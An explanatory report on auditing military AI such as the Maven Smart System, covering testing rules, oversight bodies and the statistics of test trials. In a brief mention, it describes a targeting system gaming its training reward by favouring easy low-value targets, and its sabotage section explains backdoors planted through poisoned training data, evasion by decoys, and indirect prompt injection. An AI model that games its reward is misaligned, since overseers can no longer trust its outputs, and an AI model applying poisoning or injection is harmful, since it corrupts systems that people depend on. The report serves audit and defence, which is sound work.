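# Auditing military AI for malfunction, sabotage and unintended harm, and the problem of operator over-reliance

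## What is audited, and the four ways it can go wrong

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that normally takes human intelligence, such as recognising a vehicle in a satellite picture, ranking targets, proposing a plan or steering a weapon. Auditing such a system means checking it, its records and its use against stated requirements, and the auditor must not be the person who built it. The US Department of Defense had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Most public documents on the subject are American, and an unusual amount is public about one American system, the Maven Smart System.

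Maven puts many streams of intelligence on one map and helps military staff get from spotting a target to striking it. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a Pentagon official who said at an event that Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said at the same event that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In October the Marine Corps opened it to every command, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO bought it in 2025, though Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces, according to *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish news story by TVN24 that draws on Reuters.

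### What goes in and what comes out

*Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, so people should name the system they mean. Auditors can tell the kinds apart most quickly by their inputs and outputs.

An object recognition system takes in pictures or video and outputs a box around part of the image, with a label such as "tank" and usually a confidence score. The output contains no advice about what to do with the object.

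A decision-support system processes information and recommends an action, which a person approves or rejects. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*, analysts ask for targets in an area and get a ranked list, each entry with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians nearby. An analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it. When the target looks ready to move, the analyst asks for options that use weapons already on station. The new option has a larger blast radius and a new estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a military lawyer have to weigh this option against letting the target go.

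Some weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets themselves. In papers it gave the United Nations, the United States defines lethal autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) notes that critics find this definition too broad because it may include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. The Israeli Harpy, a drone from the late 1980s that homes in on radar signals, fits the definition although it has only simple tracking functions. The Russian Lancet, widely used in Ukraine, reportedly chooses targets with AI.

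An agentic system takes a goal, often in plain language, and pursues it over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. It might produce a briefing or a draft plan for a command staff. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) examined early military products based on large language models (the technology behind chatbots) and found vendors offering a single assistant that would identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, propose plans and send commands to a drone. Because its tasks have no clear boundary, such a tool is particularly hard to test, and users will push it into work that nobody has tested.

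### From sensor to approval in Maven

Strictly, "Maven" is a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and includes several AI projects. The Maven Smart System is the platform on the user's screen, which the government owns and the company Palantir builds. The most detailed public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A strike on a newly spotted target goes roughly like this:

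1. Satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents flow into one map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Object-recognition models scan the imagery and put a yellow box around each potential target.
3. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.
4. For a target that the user selects, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel.
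5. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result through the same interface.

A fixed site can also come from an existing intelligence record instead of a new detection, in which case the analyst's check on the yellow box doesn't cover it. Language models added on top of this system answer questions in ordinary English and look for patterns across thousands of detections. A tool called Maven Agent Studio provides interactive assistants.

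Preparing a list of proposed targets took staff hours in past conflicts, but in the lead-up to the attack on Iran much of that work took several minutes, according to officials quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a US Army corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that drew on more than 2,000. The smaller cell also has about a hundredth as many people who could notice a mistake.

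How much the final approval matters depends on how an armed force sets up the system. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports an example from a Palantir representative in which the platform sends a message directly to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot need only confirm by releasing the missile. This is formally still decision support, but it comes close to a weapon that selects its own target.

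### Rules that nobody wrote

In older software, a programmer writes the rules. A radar-seeking weapon might contain a line like "if the signal's frequency lies between these two values, steer towards it". A reviewer can read that line and check, without a field test, whether any civilian radar falls in that range. Early decision-support systems, which date from the 1970s, relied on large hand-made decision trees, according to Wood and colleagues. A patient reader could follow those too.

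A trained model has no such lines. Its builders start with a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers, often millions, and a collection of examples labelled with the right answers. (For Maven, the Wikipedia article *Project Maven* gives at least 4 million human-labelled images of military objects.) The computer runs an image through the function, compares the output with the label, and adjusts the numbers slightly to bring the next output closer. After enough rounds, the function gets most of the examples right, and the function and its numbers together are the model. Those numbers determine how the model tells a rocket launcher from a lorry, but typically no single number stands for "launcher". The model may rely on tubes and wheels, or just as easily on the sandy ground where most of the launchers in the training pictures happened to stand.

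The second kind of rule works until the surroundings change. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in the desert. Probasco and colleagues note that a model that finds flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston would not necessarily find them in Germany. Even varied training data may not be enough. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a weapon whose model was trained on data from many climates but whose engineers test it only in temperate Europe. As they keep adjusting it to do better in those tests, its performance in the tropics may get worse without their noticing.

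Since nobody can check a model's learned rules line by line, most of the evidence has to come from its behaviour. The map display and database connections around the model are ordinary code, so ordinary code review works on them. Testing means gathering data on how a system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging those data against stated criteria. For example, "the model found 87 of 100 launchers at dusk" is a test result, and "87 is below the 90 required by the contract" is an evaluation. US practice separates developmental testing, done while engineers can still change the design, from operational testing, done with ordinary troops in realistic conditions. The US Department of Defense has separate guidebooks for developmental testing of AI-enabled systems (*Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook*, 2025) and autonomous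 systems (*Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook*, 2025), while *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of both.

A builder can do all of that alone, but an audit needs an outsider. The auditor may repeat some tests, but will also ask whether those tests covered the conditions of actual use, whether the troops have the same version the testers had, and who approved what.

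### One burnt water tanker, four explanations

Suppose an army buys a tool that marks rocket launchers in drone video. Its specification allows it to mark at most 2 of every 100 civilian trucks as launchers, in any weather. Later, the army destroys a water tanker.

The error may have been a malfunction, meaning that the system failed to meet its specification. In that case, the model marks 15 of every 100 civilian trucks as launchers in blowing dust, and the tanker was one of them. The error was unintended, and nobody had tested the tool in dust.

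It may have been sabotage, meaning that someone made the system fail on purpose. An enemy agent at the firm that labels the training pictures could have added a few hundred pictures of trucks with an orange tarpaulin and labelled every one "launcher". The model would still work well on everything else, but it would label a tanker "launcher" if someone tied an orange tarpaulin to it.

In a case of unintended harm, the system works as specified, but the data or the specification is wrong. Suppose the army also asked the tool to flag every heavy vehicle inside a known rocket depot, but the list of depots is eight years old and one of them is now a waterworks. The goal can also be at fault. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a system that learns to prioritize easily confirmed, low-value targets over important ones because its training happened to reward that.

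Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output more often than its accuracy in that situation justifies. If 80 of the tool's 100 boxes in dust are right and the operator accepts 99, at least 19 of the accepted boxes are wrong. In the tanker strike, the operator should have caught the error, because the video showed people filling buckets from the tanker. After a shift of correct boxes, the operator approved the strike in four seconds, but one hasty approval does not establish over-reliance. A main cause of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's recommendation over contrary evidence or one's own judgement.

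The wreck looks the same in all four cases. The tests that would have given warning have little in common:

| Problem | What would reveal it | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Running the system on cases with known answers, in every condition the specification names | Tests in good weather only |
| Sabotage | Tracing where data and model files came from; searching the model for hidden behaviour | Accuracy tests on ordinary cases |
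| Unintended harm | Comparing the records and the specification with the world as it is now | Any test that scores the system against that same specification |
| Over-reliance | Giving operators cases in which the machine is wrong and counting how many they accept | Any test of the machine alone |

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. If a model trained in forests fails in the desert, that is a malfunction if the specification required it to work there. If the specification never mentioned deserts, the model met the specification, and the army's mistake was leaving them out. The distinction determines who has to fix the problem, because the supplier is responsible for malfunctions and the customer for the specification.

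Sabotage should also be divided into tampering with a model during training and deceiving a finished one. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies attacks partly by the stage of a model's life at which they happen. It calls corrupting the training data "data poisoning" and misleading a finished model "evasion", which it illustrates with stray road markings that steer a driverless car towards oncoming traffic. The military counterparts of these markings are decoys and false sensor signals. Evasion leaves the training data and model files unaltered, so an auditor who inspected all of them would find nothing wrong. Testers look for this weakness much as they look for malfunctions, by running decoys through the system. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy lists a newer form for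 agentic systems, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the system will read.

The orange tarpaulin is the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the agent planted by altering the training data months before. The tarpaulin is easy to mistake for a decoy on the day, but it works only because of the altered data.

Several of the four problems can also occur in one strike. For example, dust produces a wrong box, and the operator looks the place up and finds it on the old list as a "rocket depot", so the check seems to confirm the error instead of stopping it. Officials described both stale data and over-reliance to the Los Angeles Times in the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, although Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

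The effects of such faults multiply. The chance that the army strikes a given civilian truck is the chance that the model wrongly marks it, times the chance that the operator accepts the mark. At the model's specified error rate of 2 in 100, with an alert operator who rejects nine wrong marks in ten, the army would strike 0.2 of every 100 civilian trucks. Dust alone raises that to 1.5. An over-reliant operator who rejects only one wrong mark in ten, working with a sound model, raises it to 1.8. Dust and the over-reliant operator together raise it to 13.5, nearly seventy times the original rate. Even that may be too low, because this assumes that the operator sees as well in dust as in clear air.

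## Who must test military AI, and who checks the testers

Several groups should examine a tool like the launcher marker before troops rely on it. The developer trains the model and tests it before delivery. The programme office, the team in the ministry or armed service that buys the tool, writes the specification. Developmental testers, who normally work alongside that office, check the tool against the specification. Operational testers have ordinary troops use it to find out whether it helps them. Legal reviewers decide whether the army may lawfully use it. Outside auditors check whether the other groups did their work.

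A developer wants to be paid and a programme manager wants to meet a deadline, so either may stop testing once the results look good. For major weapons, American law therefore keeps the contractor's employees out of operational tests, except in jobs they would also do in combat, such as maintenance. But outsiders know the system less well and depend on the builder for logs, model files and earlier results. In practice, an auditor's independence depends on who chose the test cases, who can see the failed runs and who can block the report. If the supplier picked the 100 launchers at dusk, finding 87 of them is weak evidence of how well the system finds launchers at dusk in general.

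Operational testers can also catch a mistake in the specification itself. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), stresses that operational tests assess whether a weapon is useful in combat rather than whether it meets its technical requirements. If the specification omits desert conditions, for example, a developmental tester who works only from that specification won't test for them.

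### Legal review of new weapons

The oldest relevant duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. It binds Britain and China, among other states, but not the United States, Israel or India, which have not joined the Protocol. The Pentagon's own policy nevertheless requires legal reviews of new weapons.

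Article 36 doesn't prescribe a method for reviewing weapons. Each state chooses its own reviewers and doesn't have to publish their findings. The reviewers also depend on the testers, because a lawyer can't judge whether a weapon distinguishes soldiers from civilians without knowing how often it confuses them and in what conditions.

AI makes the article harder to apply. A system like Maven recommends targets but does not fire on them, and lawyers disagree about whether such software counts as a new weapon, means or method of warfare. The article also has no rule for when an update amounts to a new weapon. If a supplier retrains the launcher model in May, a legal review from March describes a model that the troops no longer use.

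### What the American rules require

The rules differ a good deal in how firmly they bind, so it helps to see them side by side.

| Rule | Main requirement | Whom it binds | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (1977) | Decide whether a new weapon would be unlawful | States that joined the Protocol | Nobody, unless the state leaves the treaty |
| US law on operational testing | Realistic tests before full production of a major weapon | The Pentagon | Congress |
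| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senior review of autonomous weapons; human judgement over the use of force | The Pentagon | The deputy secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need |
| Instruction 5000.98 and Manual 5000.101 (2024) | Operational test plans and tests, with the manual covering AI | Programmes under the Pentagon's operational test office | The Pentagon |
| Responsible AI tenets (2021) | Oversight, verification and monitoring of AI | Nobody strictly; officials expect staff to follow them | No waiver necessary |

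The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them. Developers and testers must show that the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, stays within limits of time and area, and resists enemy interference.

The directive has a large gap in its coverage of Maven. The senior review doesn't apply as long as a person selects the targets, and most readers take the "weapon" to be the drone or missile. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that picks targets and assigns weapons to them should itself count as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues instead for tightening the existing terms, because officials and commentators already use them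 interchangeably.

Both proposals responded to an order from President Trump. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the text every year after that. News coverage up to the start of December mentions no revised text, so the 2023 version is probably still in force, though an unpublished revision may exist.

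The same memorandum requires testing of AI across the national security agencies. It defines "reliability" as performing as required under given conditions, and "robustness" as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside the intended operating conditions. A forest-trained model that fails in the desert could therefore be reliable and still fall short of the President's policy. The memorandum also forbids companies from materially changing AI systems that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which should help auditors establish which version they are examining. Officials had 120 days to submit standard test methods for review, but some of these may stay classified. The memorandum binds agencies but gives nobody outside government a right to enforce it in court.

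Instruction 5000.98 sets the general rules for operational testing of the programmes that the Pentagon's test office oversees, and Manual 5000.101 applies them to AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The law on operational testing was written for ships, aircraft and missiles, whose production Congress can hold up. Congress has also said that software bought by a special fast route doesn't count as a major programme. So for much military AI, the detailed duty to test comes from the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change.

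In September 2026, the Pentagon's CIO gave developers further duties, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams that use AI to write Pentagon software must review its output as rigorously as human code, and a person must approve changes to anything critical for safety or security. Teams must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used. These rules cover AI as a programming tool, so they don't require anyone to test a target-recognition model. But an auditor can use the records to investigate when ordinary code around such a model is faulty.

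### Britain, NATO and the countries that publish less

Britain's main requirements are in Joint Service Publication 936, which the Ministry of Defence issued in November 2024. It covers AI throughout British defence, from office software to weapons. Its first part is a directive that ministry staff must follow and that applies to suppliers through their contracts. Each part of the ministry has a senior officer who is accountable for responsible AI. These officers published a report in 2025, but because they work for the ministry, it is a self-assessment and cannot replace an outside audit. Legal reviews under Article 36 are a separate duty, and ministry lawyers carry them out.

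In 2021, NATO adopted six principles for responsible use of AI, including reliability and traceability. In 2022, it set up a review board to turn the principles into a certification standard. The principles are a political commitment. Each member still tests and legally reviews its own weapons, so NATO's purchase of Maven didn't create a common test requirement for its members.

India's defence staff launched a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in October 2024. It gives the services criteria such as robustness, security and transparency, but it is only guidance, and there seem to be no public results from its use. China introduced general regulations for testing military equipment in February 2022. Neither China nor Israel appears to have published test requirements specific to military AI, so outsiders have no standard to hold them to, though both may well have internal requirements.

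### The Pentagon's test office loses half its staff

The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), is the Pentagon's main internal check on the armed services' testing. Congress created it in 1983, and it reports to both Congress and the secretary of defense. On 27 May 2025 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered sharp cuts to the office. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops.

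The office went from 94 people to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). That left 30 civilians (down from 82), 15 uniformed staff (up from 12) and one senior leader. The Washington Times (2025) reported that contractor support was to end within seven days unless the office's leaders asked for a review. POGO points out that contractors had traditionally filled the gaps in the staff's expertise. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

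A year later, the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the test office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The finding covers weapons in general, but such gaps are likely in AI because testing it requires skills that few testers had even before the changes.

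The office's acting director, Carroll Quade, gives a more favourable account in DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), writing that the office has kept its objectivity and independence. He wants to greatly reduce, and if possible eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational tests, so that testers find problems while they are still cheap to fix. This has some merit, because if the supplier has already tested the launcher marker on 200 civilian trucks in dust, it is wasteful for the army to ignore those results and film 200 more. But the army needs to know who chose the trucks, how thick the dust was and whether the supplier threw out any bad runs. The office has lost many of the skilled people it needs to check this, and those who do the checking need enough time.

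Part of the testing may soon move to a new command for autonomous warfare, due by October 2027. Hegseth ordered preparations for it on 30 September 2026. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* predicts that a single task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. The people who decide whether an autonomous weapon is good enough would then answer to a commander whose job is to get such weapons into use. This would not be entirely new, because the armed services already run operational tests of their own weapons.

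### Thirty days to field a new model

The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, set a faster pace in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memo that Hegseth signed on 9 January. It orders the department's chief digital and AI office to arrange with suppliers for troops to have the latest models within 30 days of their public release. This must be a primary criterion in future purchases of models. The target covers "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose ones from commercial laboratories, so it would not automatically apply to a specialised model that finds launchers in drone video. But the strategy also calls for AI agents in everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes, and those are built on frontier models.

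Thirty days is a short time to test such a model. Unless the supplier gives the department early access, that time has to cover security approval, connection to military networks and any testing with troops. A new release may then start another thirty-day period before users have learnt where the last version fails, and evidence about the old version applies only partly to the new one.

The memo lists "test and evaluation and certification" among possible blockers, along with contracting and hiring rules. It creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech three days after the memo, Hegseth said that barriers in these areas now counted as "operational risks", according to Lopez's report for the department, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

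The board cannot waive the law on testing major weapons. Directive 3000.09, Instruction 5000.98, Manual 5000.101 and the Responsible AI tenets are non-statutory, but it is unclear how far the board can waive them in practice, because Hegseth's memo names none of them as a candidate for waiver and the directive has its own waiver procedure. The memo also does not require the board to publish its decisions. Anyone auditing an American system fielded since January 2026 should therefore ask which requirements were waived before checking the programme's compliance.

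The under secretary for research and engineering runs the waiver board. According to GAO, the department placed the chief digital and AI office under the same official in August 2025; the office had previously reported directly to the deputy secretary. The office contains the Responsible AI Division, whose staff are supposed to build trust in AI through testing and monitoring and also streamline policy barriers. If someone in the division objects to a waiver, the objection now goes up to the official who runs the board.

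### What the Government Accountability Office found

GAO published its review of responsible AI at the Pentagon on 14 October 2026. In 2022, the department had turned its six tenets into a plan with 64 lines of effort. Military Times reported that 29 of them were still incomplete as of April 2026. The Responsible AI Division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and officials thought they were unlikely to fill the rest during the restructuring.

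A working council is meant to let different parts of the department compare problems and solutions. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO this was because the division was busy with other work, such as guidance on generative AI. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they ran into problems that more collaboration could have eased. The council is meeting again, but it has no charter that sets out its duties or how often it should meet.

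GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department, such as military services and defence agencies, about one AI project each. The survey ran from June to August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Seven respondents said that somebody would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know. Six said their offices had identified risks in operational use, and four said theirs had not. Four said that none of their project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets. However, all ten had taken at least one step towards proper governance, and nine had set up oversight bodies or begun to.

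A system may still be monitored even if the answer was "don't know". Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that some projects were at an early stage, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR report republished by KJZZ. The answer is still a bad sign, because engineers have to build in logging before a system goes into use if anyone is to monitor it properly afterwards. The four offices that had identified no operational risks may have projects that carry little risk, or they may not have looked for any.

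GAO cautions that the ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are across the department. GAO did not choose them at random, and they make up under 3% of the 378 known uses, a count that officials think is too low. Even in a random sample of ten, three "don't know" answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). The respondents were also describing their own projects, and they answered before the January 2026 strategy. The survey does establish that particular projects had gaps that nobody had closed four years after the department adopted its tenets.

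In the same NPR report, Czyz described the tenets as a memo that signals what the department should do but lacks the force of an instruction. GAO's recommendations aren't binding either. GAO asked the department to write a charter for the council and address the staff shortage. The department agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October. An earlier recommendation, to define the AI workforce, remains open, and GAO had received no new information on it by September 2025.

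The Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG), an auditor inside the department, evaluated how the chief digital and AI office governs and buys AI. In the evaluation, a recommendation is "resolved" when managers have agreed to a remedy, and "closed" only after the inspectors have verified the work. A reader who takes "resolved" to mean "fixed" will overestimate how many problems the department has fixed.

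### The argument over speed

Hegseth argues for speed because he sees military AI as a race. In the strategy he wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely a system does what its users want. He argues that commercial models improve so quickly that a force using last year's version will be at a disadvantage, however carefully that version was tested. He also wants to give tools to operators, gather their feedback within days and update the tools faster than an enemy can adapt. On this view, use in the field is the most informative test, and long testing beforehand delays it.

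CSIS similarly argues from the war in Ukraine that Russia learns from every engagement and that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". It overstates the Russian lead somewhat, since it concedes in the same paper that no country has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone. But its proposal is more careful than that quotation suggests. It wants American forces to experiment in their own exercises, systematically evaluate where the systems fail, and expand autonomy in steps.

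Critics mostly accept that the competition is real but argue that haste will lose it. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the President ordered the new version of Directive 3000.09. He warned that weaker reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an allied country might then restrict American bases or overflights. An enemy who understood this could exploit poor testing by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident.

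Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI should mean the same as operationally effective AI, because operators need to know what a system can't do. Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons wrote in September 2026 that the agencies had put adoption and experimentation ahead of effective governance.

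Much of the disagreement is about whether users will notice mistakes once a system is in the field. With office software, they often will. If an assistant garbles a summary of a supply report, an officer who knows the unit may spot the error the same afternoon, so releasing the software quickly and fixing it quickly may be the better policy. A targeting tool's mistakes can be harder to notice. If it labels a water tanker as a launcher and a strike destroys the tanker, the log records a destroyed launcher, and the strike looks like a success to the developer. Developers can learn from the tool's use only if somebody checks afterward what the weapon actually hit.

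## Deciding what must be proved and how many trials it takes

Nobody can test whether a launcher marker is "safe enough" until someone has written down what it must do, in what conditions, and how often it may fail. An assurance case is a document that sets out these requirements and presents the case that the tool meets them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, divide it into claims, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. They worry most about cases with claims and evidence but no sound argument, because these look finished. For example, a supplier might claim that its tool works in the desert and attach 400 pages of good results from a test range in Norway, without showing why those results would hold in the desert.

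Vehicle recognition is one of the easier tasks to build a case for. Pomales (2025), who uses tank recognition as an example in a MITRE presentation, points out that testers of such tasks can know the right output for each input. They can know, for example, whether a truck in a picture was a launcher. They have no such answer to check a proposed battle plan against. Building a case for an agentic system is harder still, because testers can't easily say which conditions their tests have to match. The US Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 leaves out generative AI until test procedures for it mature.

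### An assurance case for the launcher marker

*Certification of embedded systems* gives a MITRE definition that ties an assurance case to "a given application in a given environment". *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) provides a template that replaces the vague term "acceptably safe" with the claim that the system meets every requirement on a list, and adds a separate claim that meeting those requirements makes the system safe enough. The builders write the list by identifying how the system could cause harm and setting numerical targets.

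One way the launcher marker could cause harm is by marking a civilian truck that the army then strikes. The specified limit of 2 in every 100 applies in any weather, but testers can't film in every kind of weather, so the case needs a narrower claim:

> The tool marks fewer than 2% of civilian tankers, flatbeds and tipper trucks as launchers when it runs the current model on video from the army's daylight camera, over farmland or desert, in clear air or blowing dust.

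This claim does not cover night, snow, forests or thermal cameras, so troops who want to use the tool in any of those cases need new evidence. A second claim, with the same limits, is that the tool finds at least 90% of launchers.

The main evidence is how many civilian trucks testers filmed in each condition and how many of those the tool marked. Manual 5000.101 requires an independent test set for this. The set shares no examples with the developer's data, the developer never sees it, and it includes examples unlike those in training.

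The argument then has to connect the test to actual use. Richard and colleagues write that test evidence comes from a particular article, under particular conditions, at particular sampled points, using particular measures, and that it supports a claim about the fielded system only as far as each of these matches reality. For the launcher marker, an auditor could ask:

- Did the testers run the same model file, camera and video compression that the drones use?
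- Was the dust as thick, and the sun as low, as the troops will meet?
- Do the trucks in the test resemble the ones on local roads, including old and overloaded ones?
- Did the testers count a truck as a failure if the tool marked it even briefly? An operator may need only one mark to act.

Old footage may not be good enough, even if another programme has already used it. The US Department of Defense requires officials to accredit data for a specific intended use, according to its guidebook on developmental testing. When the guidebook came out in February 2025, the department had issued no official guidance on how to do that.

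The case should also list what would defeat the claim. If the supplier changes the model or the army fits a new camera, the test no longer covers the system the troops are using. If the enemy starts bolting water tanks onto its launchers, the trucks in the test are the wrong ones. If some of the test trucks turn up in the training data, the results probably overstate the system's performance. Someone has to be responsible for watching for each of these, and the case needs an expiry date so that it lapses even if one is missed.

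The tool can also be dangerous even when the claim is true. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) explicitly assumes that the learned component's requirements are correct and leaves the proof to the safety case for the whole system. If nobody writes that safety case, there will be no check on, for example, whether a depot on the target list has since become a waterworks.

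### How many clean trials

Suppose the true failure rate is p, where a failure means that the tool marks a civilian truck as a launcher. One trial is clean with probability 1 − p, so n independent trials are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the chance of 299 clean trials is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. A tester who gets 299 clean trials can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1%.

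After n trials with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the rate p at which such a run would have a 5% chance of happening. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). This is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

A tool that fails in exactly 1% of trials has about a 37% chance of getting through 100 trials without failing. A run of 100 clean trials therefore gives only about 63% confidence that a tool's failure rate is below 1%. Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* calculates this confidence correctly, but wrongly concludes that there is still a 37% probability that the rate is higher. That probability also depends on how good such tools usually are.

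A test plan can also allow a few failures, at the cost of more trials. Collins (2010), in *Binomial Distribution*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives the rule: take the smallest n for which a tool exactly at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of producing that many failures or fewer. With one failure allowed, that chance is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1). The rule gives these numbers of trials:

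| To show a failure rate below | With no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 | 313 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

A requirement of this kind contains two percentages, reliability and confidence, and even specialists mix them up. Collins's own later calculation shows that 29 clean runs give 90% reliability with 95% confidence, but his summary swaps the two figures. Showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence takes 45 clean runs.

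The extra trials mainly protect a good supplier from being rejected through bad luck. A tool that wrongly marks one civilian truck in 1,000 has a tenth of the error rate that a 1% limit allows, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 trials. Under the plan with 473 trials and one permitted failure, its chance of being rejected falls to 8%.

The testers must choose the plan before they start. Suppose they aim for 299 clean trials, get one failure, and then decide to continue to 473. A tool with a true failure rate of 1% has two chances to pass, so it passes 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. An auditor should therefore compare the date of the test plan with the date of the first result.

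Similar arithmetic applies to the claim that the tool finds 90% of launchers. According to Collins's table for 100 trials, it has to find 96 out of 100 to show this with 95% confidence (finding 95 puts the lower limit at 89.8%). But a score of 87 doesn't show that the tool is worse than 90% either, since a tool with a true rate of 90% would score 87 or lower about one time in five. For scores from 87 to 95, the verdict depends on whether the supplier has to prove that the tool meets the claim or the buyer has to prove that it doesn't. The contract should put the burden on the supplier. Otherwise the smallest tests would be the easiest to pass, because they are the least likely to show that a tool falls short.

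### Three hundred pictures of ten trucks

These formulas assume that the trials are independent, and frames taken from video usually aren't. Suppose a tester films ten civilian trucks, takes 30 frames of each, and finds that the tool marks none of the 300 frames. If the tool gets one frame of a truck right, it will almost certainly get the next one right, because the truck, the angle and the dust are the same. The test is therefore closer to ten trials than to 300. Ten clean trials only show that the failure rate is below 26%, whereas 300 independent ones would show that it is below 1%.

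Statisticians make a rough correction for this by dividing the number of pictures by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of pictures per truck and r is how strongly results for the same truck agree, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). With r at 0.5, the 300 pictures count as about 19 trials and the bound is about 15%. An auditor can't estimate r from a test with no failures, so the cautious choice is to count each truck as one trial. Brightened or rotated copies of the pictures don't add to that count. An auditor should ask how many different trucks, places and days are in the test set before asking how many images it has.

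The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. Suppose they run 299 clean trials, 270 in clear air and 29 in dust. The 1% bound is valid for that mix, but the 29 dust trials alone show only that the failure rate in dust is below about 10%. A unit that deploys in the dust season should plan on the 10% figure. If only five of the 299 trucks were water tankers, the bound for tankers is 45%. Drug safety specialists have the same problem with side effects that no patient in a trial had, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the 3/n rule separately to age and gender groups.

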